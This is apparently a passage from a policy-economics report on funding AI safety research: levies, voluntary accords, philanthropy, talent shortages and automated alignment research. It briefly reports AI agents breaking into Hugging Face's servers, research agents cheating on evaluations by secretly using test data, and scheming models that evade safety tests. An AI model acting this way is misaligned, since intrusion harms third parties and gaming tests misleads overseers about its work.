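Other industries have used levies to pay for shared research. Australian grain growers pay about 1% of the value of their crops into a research fund, and the government also contributes. The levy solves the free-rider problem among growers. Growers also earn more from better wheat, whereas most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to people outside the labs. Labs would therefore have less reason than growers to support a large levy.

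Raising money doesn't guarantee results. For three decades, American nuclear utilities collected a fee from their customers and paid it into a federal fund for disposing of their waste. The fund grew to tens of billions of dollars, but the United States still has no permanent repository for the waste because politicians couldn't agree on where to put it. An AI safety fund could have a similar problem if it raised money faster than anyone found good projects.

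Instead of making labs pay into a fund, governments could require each one to spend a minimum share of its own research budget on safety. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets to safety. A government could turn this appeal into a legal requirement.

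One-third of Anthropic's R&D budget would be $6.5 billion, about six times the $1.1 billion estimate. A rule requiring labs to spend that share on safety research keeps the money with people who know the lab's models and can test them. Because the rule binds every lab, a careful one doesn't fall behind its competitors by complying. But each lab can still choose the safety research that most helps its products, which it would have funded anyway.

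A required share would also give labs a much stronger incentive than a levy would to relabel capability research as safety research. By the broadest definition in the previous section, Anthropic already spends $2.9 billion on safety and reliability, so it would be 45% of the way to the target without doing any new research. It could then get closer by counting work that makes its models both safer and more capable. Reclassifying $1 billion of capability research would save a lab $50 million under a 5% levy, but under a required share it would reduce the genuine safety research the lab has to add by $1 billion.

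The most relevant evidence on required spending shares comes from India, where larger companies have had to spend 2% of their profits on social causes since 2014. In a 2018 study, Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna found that companies spending less than 2% before the rule then spent more, while large companies already spending above 2% cut back. A minimum for safety research could similarly raise spending at the most careless lab and give the most careful one an excuse to do less.

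All of this evidence comes from outside AI, as no country appears to have imposed a safety levy or a required research share on frontier labs. If the aim is to raise money that labs can't easily avoid paying, a levy on all R&D or computing power looks better than a required share. It would work best alongside rules that make labs use what the fund discovers. (Compulsory insurance could also pay for research, but only up to what it saved insurers in claims.)

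### What the White House Accord requires

The US federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

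The Accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House announced some on December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has agreed that by December 31 it will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review its compliance.

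None of these commitments obliges anyone to fund research. A lab could form the monitoring team by moving existing staff, perhaps from research, and an auditor mostly applies methods others have invented. The roadmap could lead to new research if a lab promises controls that don't exist yet, but a lab can list only controls it already knows how to build. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises.

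Voluntary rules are common elsewhere too. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law. One of them is the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks but doesn't tell them how much to spend on research. Such a duty can still create demand for research if regulators reject a weak test and the lab has to pay for a better one.

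The Accord may also become legally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this change. It would stop a company from abandoning its promises when a competitor did, but companies still wouldn't have to pay for research unless the government added a spending requirement.

### The United Nations' call for a global framework

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines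 for frontier AI and on methods of verifying its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Shared methods and incident reports are public goods, and a framework could help countries stop duplicating one another's tests. But in Xinhua's account of his proposals, Guterres doesn't say who would pay for research. The summit asked governments, companies and foundations for money, but mainly to build AI capacity in poorer countries, including regional pools of chips. That addresses the worry that safety rules will hold those countries back. The money would pay for research on catastrophic risk only if some researchers with access to the chips chose to work on it.

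A framework could reduce free-riding by fixing each country's contribution. The United Nations already divides its regular budget among its members, largely according to national income. If countries shared the cost of a $1 billion research fund in the same way, the United States would owe $220 million, 20 times the current budget of its AI center. China would owe about $200 million, and Britain about $40 million, half of what its institute seems to spend each year.

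Even a fixed contribution is hard to enforce. Countries often pay their UN dues late, and the main penalty is losing their General Assembly vote once they are about two years behind. The two countries that would owe the most are also competing to lead in AI, and each would want to know whether the other was using the shared research to make its models safer or more capable.

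## What do philanthropists pay?

Philanthropists gave about $500 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly five times the yearly cost of the British, American and Canadian safety institutes. They may give more than three times as much in 2026. More than half of the money in both years comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving.

### Who gives, and for what

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, mostly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organization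 led by Geoffrey Irving, whose team at OpenAI first applied human feedback to language models.

Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If these commitments are paid in equal annual installments, the two groups will receive about $58 million of the $138 million in the first year.

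For most other funders, the best source is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest whose figures are often guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical safety, security, fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly gifts it recommends to rich donors |
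| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Model safety, biosecurity, cybersecurity, young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million | Mostly AI, including policy |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | New in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |

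Including a few smaller funders, the total is about $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice, because funders give to one another. The 2026 total is also uncertain. For example, the bulletin's figure for Longview is double the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year. The bulletin puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $400 million, the sum of public grants from two of its funds.

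The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives $34.92 million as the expected total for that round, all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the money, or about $30 million, went to AI, based on the websites of the 89 recipients. But Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, so part of that $30 million pays for advocacy rather than research.

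Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, made 27 grants through a $10 million safety program. Most of its other AI money goes to beneficial uses and to making AI more capable. The Long-Term Future Fund gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000 each. According to the bulletin, the fund gives about $3 million a year, less than in the past, but it hasn't published a payout report in a long time.

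A philanthropic pledge can be much larger than the safety budget it funds. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for AI resilience and curing diseases, with no deadline. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expects it to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba reports that the Foundation was working to finalize more than $130 million in resilience grants. (The bulletin counts these as grants already made.) Model safety is one of the resilience program's four areas, so an equal split would give it about $33 million. The biosecurity and cybersecurity money could also make a catastrophe less likely, though much of it will pay for protective equipment and defences, not research.

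The Foundation's other programs are larger. It has announced $100 million for life sciences, and Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) reports more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Another $50 million goes to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Coefficient also makes broader AI grants, such as the $10–30 million advertised for research and policy on AI and health in poorer countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026).

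Even the broad count, $1.8 billion, is only about 9% of what Anthropic alone spends on R&D in a year. But it is more than the middle estimate of Anthropic's safety spending, $1.1 billion.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes the sources of charitable money that depend on the share price. At the closing price on November 23, $87.64, they were worth roughly:

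| Source | Value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Part around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match of employees' shares | $49 billion | After the employees give |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In its filing, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a founder could withdraw one without breaching a contract. The founders also haven't decided who will receive the money. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledges at $79.4 billion in October, using the last private share price. At the listing price, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion,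 they were worth $112 billion. If the company's value fell to $1 trillion, they would be worth about $75 billion.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Many employees will put the shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants later. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so a charity could wait years for the money.

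None of these estimates shows how much would go to safety work. The most widely quoted projection, by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, is that the AI listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets for all causes. If the owners spent a tenth of that each year, annual American giving would rise by $37 billion.

Suppose Anthropic's founders and employees also spend a tenth each year, and a tenth of that goes to catastrophic-risk research. The employees' shares and the match would provide about $700 million a year and the founders $1.2 billion. The total of $1.9 billion is roughly what the whole field expects in 2026. If 1% of the spending went to the research instead, the total would be $190 million.

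There is reason to expect AI safety research to receive a generous share. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and ranks AI among the most neglected risks. However, Dario Amodei announced the founders' pledge in an essay that stressed the danger of extreme inequality, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that at least one founder will soon donate to a government savings program for children.

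Anthropic's own gifts have mostly gone to causes other than catastrophic-risk safety research. The company has committed $200 million to work on the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $50 million to Bay Area charities. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which lobbies for AI safeguards.

The Public Benefit Fund may do little for safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety and interpretability research stays inside the company because it has for-profit value as well as public benefit, while the Fund is for other things, such as large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people. By that reasoning, though, the Fund would suit safety research with no for-profit value, which a company is most likely to neglect.

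### Why people give, and whose gift they displace

If donors care only about how much safety research gets done, they will give less when someone else gives more. Suppose Dana and Eli each have $60 million for charity, and each gives to safety research until its total budget equals what they have left for other causes. They each give $20 million, so the research gets $40 million and each has $40 million left.

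Suppose $10 million of Dana's fortune passes to Eli. Dana then gives $10 million, Eli gives $30 million, and the research still gets $40 million. The economist Peter Warr proved in 1983 that moving money between donors doesn't change the total funding, as long as they all keep giving and care only about that total and the money they have left. A tax on Dana and Eli that pays for the same research wouldn't change the total either, unless it took more than they were already giving.

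New money raises the total, but by less than the amount given. If a foundation that had never funded safety gives $15 million, Dana and Eli each cut their gift by $5 million, and the total rises by $5 million, to $45 million. With nine such donors instead of two, the total would rise by only $1.5 million.

Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, although this theory, taken literally, predicts that almost nobody would give to a cause with many supporters. To explain why people give, the economist James Andreoni proposed in 1990 that they also enjoy the giving itself, a feeling he called "warm glow." If donors give only for the warm glow, they have no reason to give less when a foundation contributes, so the foundation's $15 million raises total funding by the full $15 million.

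Real donors seem to fall in between. Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied American charities that received government grants, and estimated in 2011 that each grant dollar reduced private donations by about 75 cents. Most of the drop happened because the charities did less fundraising, not because donors cut their gifts in response to the grants.

Large AI safety funders are probably closer to Dana than most donors are, because they look for causes that others neglect. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that this is partly why it doesn't spend more on American democracy. When a new donor funds alignment research, a funder like this may move its own money to something else. If the money goes to another neglected safety project, the field loses nothing. If it goes to farm animal welfare,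 which Coefficient also funds, the new donor has in effect paid for that instead of alignment research.

Coefficient Giving cites the expected wave of new donors as one reason to spend more now, so that organizations have time to grow before the new money arrives. Funders can also tie their gifts to other people's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, began matching some outside donations in 2025 (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). A match adds money only if the funder wouldn't have given the same amount anyway.

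### Does outside money let labs spend less?

Donors can displace a lab's spending as well as one another's. In the earlier example of diminishing returns, the $1 trillion lab spent $4 billion on safety research without donations. If donors paid for the first $1 billion and published the results, the lab would need to spend only $3 billion to reach the same point, and the public would gain nothing. If donors paid for the fifth billion, which the lab wouldn't fund, Americans would gain $2.1 trillion.

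Nobody appears to have measured how much donations displace companies' own spending on AI safety. Donations and Anthropic's safety spending have probably both grown since 2024, which would be unlikely if the displacement were complete. But alarm about AI and the money it earns could have increased both. Evidence from other industries is mixed. In 2000, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed studies of public research funding, and in about a third of them public money had replaced private spending.

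Displacement should be smallest where a lab can't do the job credibly itself. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and Redwood could do this partly because Coefficient had given it $36 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an investigator who depended on OpenAI's money would be less convincing. OpenAI may still have saved some staff time.

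Grants can also draw researchers out of the labs. Coefficient thinks many people at frontier labs could achieve more by starting their own projects, and it runs a program, Project Tailwind, to find and fund founders. If a lab doesn't replace a safety researcher who leaves, part of the grant only pays for work the lab would otherwise have funded. The public may still gain, since the researcher can publish without the lab's permission.

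### A few donors with similar tastes

Researchers whom Coefficient turns down have few other funders to approach. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only two people, which speeds up decisions but makes them depend heavily on those two people's judgment. New funders don't always bring in new donors. Lightcone Commons, founded in 2026, gets its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others.

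The field lost a major donor in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. The staff of FTX's Future Fund resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its grants. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

Many of the main donors also share effective altruism's ideas about which problems matter. If they are wrong about which research is promising, adding another donor with the same ideas won't correct the mistake.

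Funders have taken some steps to widen the range of opinion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked twelve people to recommend grants in 2025, with separate tracks for projects on freedom and fairness. Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's center for research on philanthropy, that Coefficient had directed more than $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz that year. That figure covers all causes, not just AI. Anthropic's employees could add many independent donors, although they share an employer and many belong to the same movement.

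### Donors who own the companies

Much of the money comes from the companies that the research is supposed to make safer. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. When Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, Tallinn led the round, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic (under an earlier name) also invested. Five of the seven funders in the table therefore have ties to early investors in one lab. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

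Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny. Suppose a foundation with $10 billion in Anthropic shares is considering a $5 million grant to a group that wants strict limits on training. If the limits would reduce the share price by 20%, and the grant makes them 1 percentage point more likely, the foundation's expected loss is $20 million, four times the grant.

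A foundation that cares about the public should accept that loss if the limits would do enough good. But the temptation to avoid the loss remains, and it is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. A better alignment method helps a lab, but a damning evaluation or a campaign for a pause can hurt it. Conflicted donors might therefore push the field toward research that labs welcome, even if they never ask a researcher to change a conclusion.

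Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they don't profit personally. But the nonprofit still has more to give away if the shares it holds rise in price.

Donors' behavior offers some reassurance. Tallinn pays for campaigns to restrict AI despite having invested in it. Coefficient funded Redwood, which investigated OpenAI. Funding tough scrutiny of Anthropic would be a better test, though Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Safety researchers have also criticized Anthropic freely. Steven Adler told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider it the lab most likely to get everyone killed. Self-censorship is harder to detect, since nobody sees the grant applications that people decide not to write.

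Owning AI shares has an advantage for a safety donor because they tend to gain most when AI is advancing fastest and safety research is most urgent. But a serious accident could make the shares fall just as everyone saw the need for the research. A donor can guard against this by selling some of the shares early, once the lockup allows it.

A few rich people are also choosing how to protect everyone else, and taxpayers help pay because donors can deduct gifts of stock. Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich debated what AI wealth means for democracy at an event described in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. In his book *Just Giving*, Reich calls large-scale philanthropy an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny. He defends foundations mainly because they can support long-term experiments that companies and elected officials won't risk, and the public can then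 judge the results and governments can take them over. Berger similarly argues for funding safety experts now, before governments are ready to regulate, because regulators could hire them later.

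## Is the field short of money, or of people and workable ideas?

AI safety research has more money than ever and far more junior applicants than jobs, but it is short of experienced people to direct the work. Researchers also disagree about which ideas would make advanced AI safe. Extra money can therefore buy a lot of research in some parts of the field and very little in others.

A research project needs skilled people, computing power, access to suitable models and a problem that somebody knows how to approach. Economists call such inputs complements because more of one makes the others more useful. A team with idle chips and nobody to design experiments gains nothing from more chips.

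### What a doubled budget buys

In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, Romer (2001) starts with a case where scientists are the only input, so research spending equals the number of scientists multiplied by their average pay. If spending doubles and no more scientists are available, their pay doubles and the amount of research stays the same.

Goolsbee (1998) argues in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that a significant part of any increase in US government research funding goes into raises, because most research spending goes on pay and higher pay increases the number of research workers only slightly. Between 1980 and 1984, a defense build-up increased federal research spending by 11% as a share of GDP. Goolsbee estimates, in figures cited by Romer, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. Mining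 and civil engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise (*Rerouting the pork barrel*).

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. When government funding raises researchers' pay, it also makes research more expensive for companies that receive none of the money, so they do less of it. Similarly, a foundation that bids up the pay of safety researchers could lead a lab to hire fewer of them.

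Suppose 1,000 safety researchers earn $300,000 each, and funders double total spending on pay from $300 million to $600 million a year. How many more researchers this adds depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%.

| Elasticity of supply | Researchers | Pay | Cost of each additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $600,000 | – |
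| 0.25 | 1,149 | $522,000 | $2.0 million |
| 1 | 1,414 | $424,000 | $724,000 |
| 4 | 1,741 | $345,000 | $405,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the budget buys only 15% more researchers. Each additional researcher costs $2.0 million, because the higher pay needed to attract them also goes to the original 1,000.

Computing power can weaken this result. Suppose half of the budget goes on chips, whose price doesn't change. If chips can partly replace people, doubling the budget raises output by 52%, assuming that output is the square root of the product of the number of researchers and the number of chips. If each researcher instead needs a fixed number of chips and can't use more, output rises by only 23%.

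When people defended research subsidies on the grounds that they also pay for equipment, Romer replied that the government should then subsidize only the equipment. American universities were spending just 5% to 7% of their research budgets on equipment. Frontier labs probably spend most of their research budgets on computing power, so Goolsbee's result should apply less strongly to them than to a physics department.

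Supply also responds more over time, partly through immigration. Romer reports that American universities awarded about 8,000 science and engineering doctorates to US citizens in 1986 and 10,000 in 1995, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) finds that nondefense research spending has raised business productivity in the long run, with returns of 140% to 210% in the paper's latest version, so raises for scientists evidently didn't absorb all the benefit. These returns provide little evidence about safety research, though, because preventing a catastrophe doesn't raise measured productivity.

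### Are good proposals going unfunded?

Two British public grant programs each funded fewer than 8% of applications. The first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to the AI Security Institute. It shortlisted 101 and announced grants for 60 in February 2026. The institute's systemic safety program received more than 300 applications, shortlisted 82 and awarded 20 grants.

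A rejection is evidence of a shortage of money only if the proposal deserved a grant. Most Alignment Project applicants failed at the first stage, where the institute judged criteria such as feasibility and the team's ability. The 41 proposals that it shortlisted but didn't fund are better evidence. At the average grant of about £450,000, funding all of them would have cost about £18 million, which is little compared with the $1.8 billion that philanthropists may give in 2026.

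Some rejections may also reflect the application process more than the applicants. *What's wrong with grantmaking* (2026) points out that an applicant has to work out what the field needs, design a project and show that they are the right person to run it. A funder that judges all three at once may turn away a capable researcher with a poor plan. The essay suggests having specialists choose and design the projects, so funders need only judge whether an applicant can carry one out.

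Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, thinks the field needs more money. It says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it can usually offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones it makes for its main donors. Such opportunities would be rare if money were plentiful everywhere. They may exist partly because Coefficient's public position keeps it from funding some kinds of projects. Established research groups seem to find money more easily. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)).

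By May 2026, Coefficient was saying it had too few people to give its money away. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by one of its managers, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient had closed an open call for proposals because its staff were busy finding founders for projects that nobody had proposed.

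Readers of the post were skeptical. One named five organizations that could each use another $10 million well, and asked why Coefficient didn't simply fund them. He had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recruits direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The manager replied that a good group may still need money because it wants other donors, because its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or because nobody has had time to review it. Another reader calculated that AI safety had only about 28 people for every grantmaker, and doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. A Coefficient employee answered that much of a grantmaker's job is bringing in people who don't work in the field yet.

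Coefficient committed $352 million in August, so the shortage of grantmakers didn't delay its grants for long. The shortage may still affect which projects get funded, since a hurried grantmaker will find it easier to renew a large grant than to investigate ten unknown applicants.

### Many trainees and few supervisors

Most new researchers enter the field through fellowships, typically a few months of supervised research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) finds that many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, they expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice as many people as the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted in the whole field.

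MATS, one of the best-known programs, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded organizations. Zurek warns that less prestigious programs may place fewer people. Some fellows might have found jobs in the field without the program, so the 80% doesn't measure the effect of the training.

Employers have trouble using all these newcomers. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that technical organizations lack senior people to supervise junior ones. Even an organization with money to spare can't hire many beginners if nobody has time to guide them, so it looks for people who can already work alone. MATS has a stake in this conclusion, since it runs a training program and asked for donations in the same report, but a shortage of supervisors would explain why jobs stay unfilled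 while thousands of applicants are rejected.

Suppose that 2,000 fellows finish this year, that 80% want to stay in the field, and that one experienced researcher can supervise four of them. They would need 400 supervisors, two-thirds of the technical safety researchers in the 2025 survey. More money for junior salaries wouldn't produce those supervisors.

Zurek also finds shortages of research managers, security specialists, heads of operations and people who understand both policy and the technology. A good research manager needn't be an outstanding researcher, so some managers could come from other fields. Zurek cautions that much of the published information comes from a few organizations, chiefly MATS and Coefficient, and that nobody has solid data on whether the field lacks leaders.

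Nonprofits also compete with the labs for experienced staff. Anthropic spends an average of more than $1.2 million a year on each employee. Safety researchers in one recent study, described below, earned $150 an hour, equivalent to about $300,000 for a full year. Donors who matched the labs' pay would get far fewer researchers with the same money, many of whom would come from the labs' own safety teams.

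A lab can expand its safety work quickly when it wants to. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved from other work, and the aftermath of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The supply of AI researchers may be nearly fixed for a year or two, but safety employs so few of them that it can grow a great deal by taking people from elsewhere. Moving people who would otherwise have worked on capabilities may also slow the race a little.

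### Disagreement over what would work

Some researchers doubt that the field has ideas worth scaling up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, shifted from technical research to advocacy in 2024 because it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. In March 2025 an interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after a much simpler technique did better at detecting harmful requests. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognize. Anthropic kept working on closely related methods.

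Researchers also disagree about whether to make AI trustworthy (alignment) or to assume that it isn't and limit the damage it can do (control). Redwood Research works on control. A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong argued that alignment was more promising.

Disagreement about which approach will work can be a reason to spend more. Suppose there are ten approaches, each with an independent 5% chance of solving the problem. Funding two gives about a 10% chance that at least one works, and funding all ten gives about 40%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption and succeed or fail together, funding all of them still gives only a 5% chance.

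Experiments may not settle these disputes soon. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light traveled through an invisible "ether", until experiments and a better theory made them give up the idea. Alignment researchers can't safely test their central claim this way, because they would have to give a very powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see whether it takes it. Bowkis and colleagues write that, at any given moment, most alignment research could be wrong without anyone being able to tell.

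### When computing power buys research labor

AI agents now do some of the research. This weakens Goolsbee's objection, because a lab can run as many copies of an agent as it has chips for without waiting for universities to train more scientists.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how often AI agents complete research tasks without help. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes's summary. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems, but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise may not be due to the agents' improvement alone.

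The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000, twice the starting salary in the earlier example. To keep the agents, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power.

Those figures cover AI research in general. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on safety research. They chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. The agents could see one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

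The agents' score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior that their method closed. The score was zero if any one of several tests showed no improvement, and a method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

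For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method, together covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it used for training, and the researchers received $150.

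The contest favored the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning entry was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead was probably luck. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, for example by secretly using test data or by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. They see the study as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones.

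All ten faults already had a test. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, identify three important tasks that have no reliable measure of success:

- judging whether good results on a test mean that a much more powerful model would be safe
- combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of the danger
- deciding which lines of research deserve more effort

Mistakes in the second task can be very large. Suppose five tests would each miss a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, 20% of the time. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they all fail because of the same flaw, the chance is still 20%. Wrongly assuming independence could therefore understate the chance of a miss by a factor of more than 600, even if every test report were accurate.

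Automation could make such mistakes harder to find. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also overlook the same problems. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer might not think to check for it.

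Cheap agents make human judgment more valuable. If agents can do 80 hours of a 100-hour project, a researcher still has to do the other 20, and so can finish at most five times as many projects, however cheap the agents become. In the MATS Research interviews, employers said that senior engineers used AI tools much better than junior engineers, who often accepted bad code. The employers expected to need fewer people for routine technical work within two to five years.

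Agents may also help capabilities research more than safety research. Programming ability is usually easy to measure, so agents can keep trying changes to a model until one improves it. If safety research depends more on judgments that nobody can score, it could fall behind even if it receives as many chips as capabilities research.

### Scarce researchers and the efficient budget

If extra money buys little safety, the efficient budget, the one that satisfies Samuelson's condition, is smaller. Jones's model has only one parameter, effectiveness, to represent how much safety the money buys.

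If scarcity raises the cost of an additional researcher from $300,000 to $2.0 million, their work must reduce risk nearly seven times as much to be worth the money. At $300,000, the researcher is worth the money to Americans if their work lowers the risk of everyone's death by about 1 in 11 billion a year. At $2.0 million, the required reduction is about 1 in 1.7 billion. Nobody can measure effects that small, but the sevenfold difference applies whatever a researcher actually achieves.

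The cost to society is smaller than the amount funders spend, however. When they double the budget and the elasticity is 0.25, about $222 million of the extra $300 million goes into raises for existing researchers. For the country as a whole, those raises are a transfer rather than a loss. A donor who wanted more safety still gets very little for that money, and a government that raises it through taxes also distorts other people's choices.

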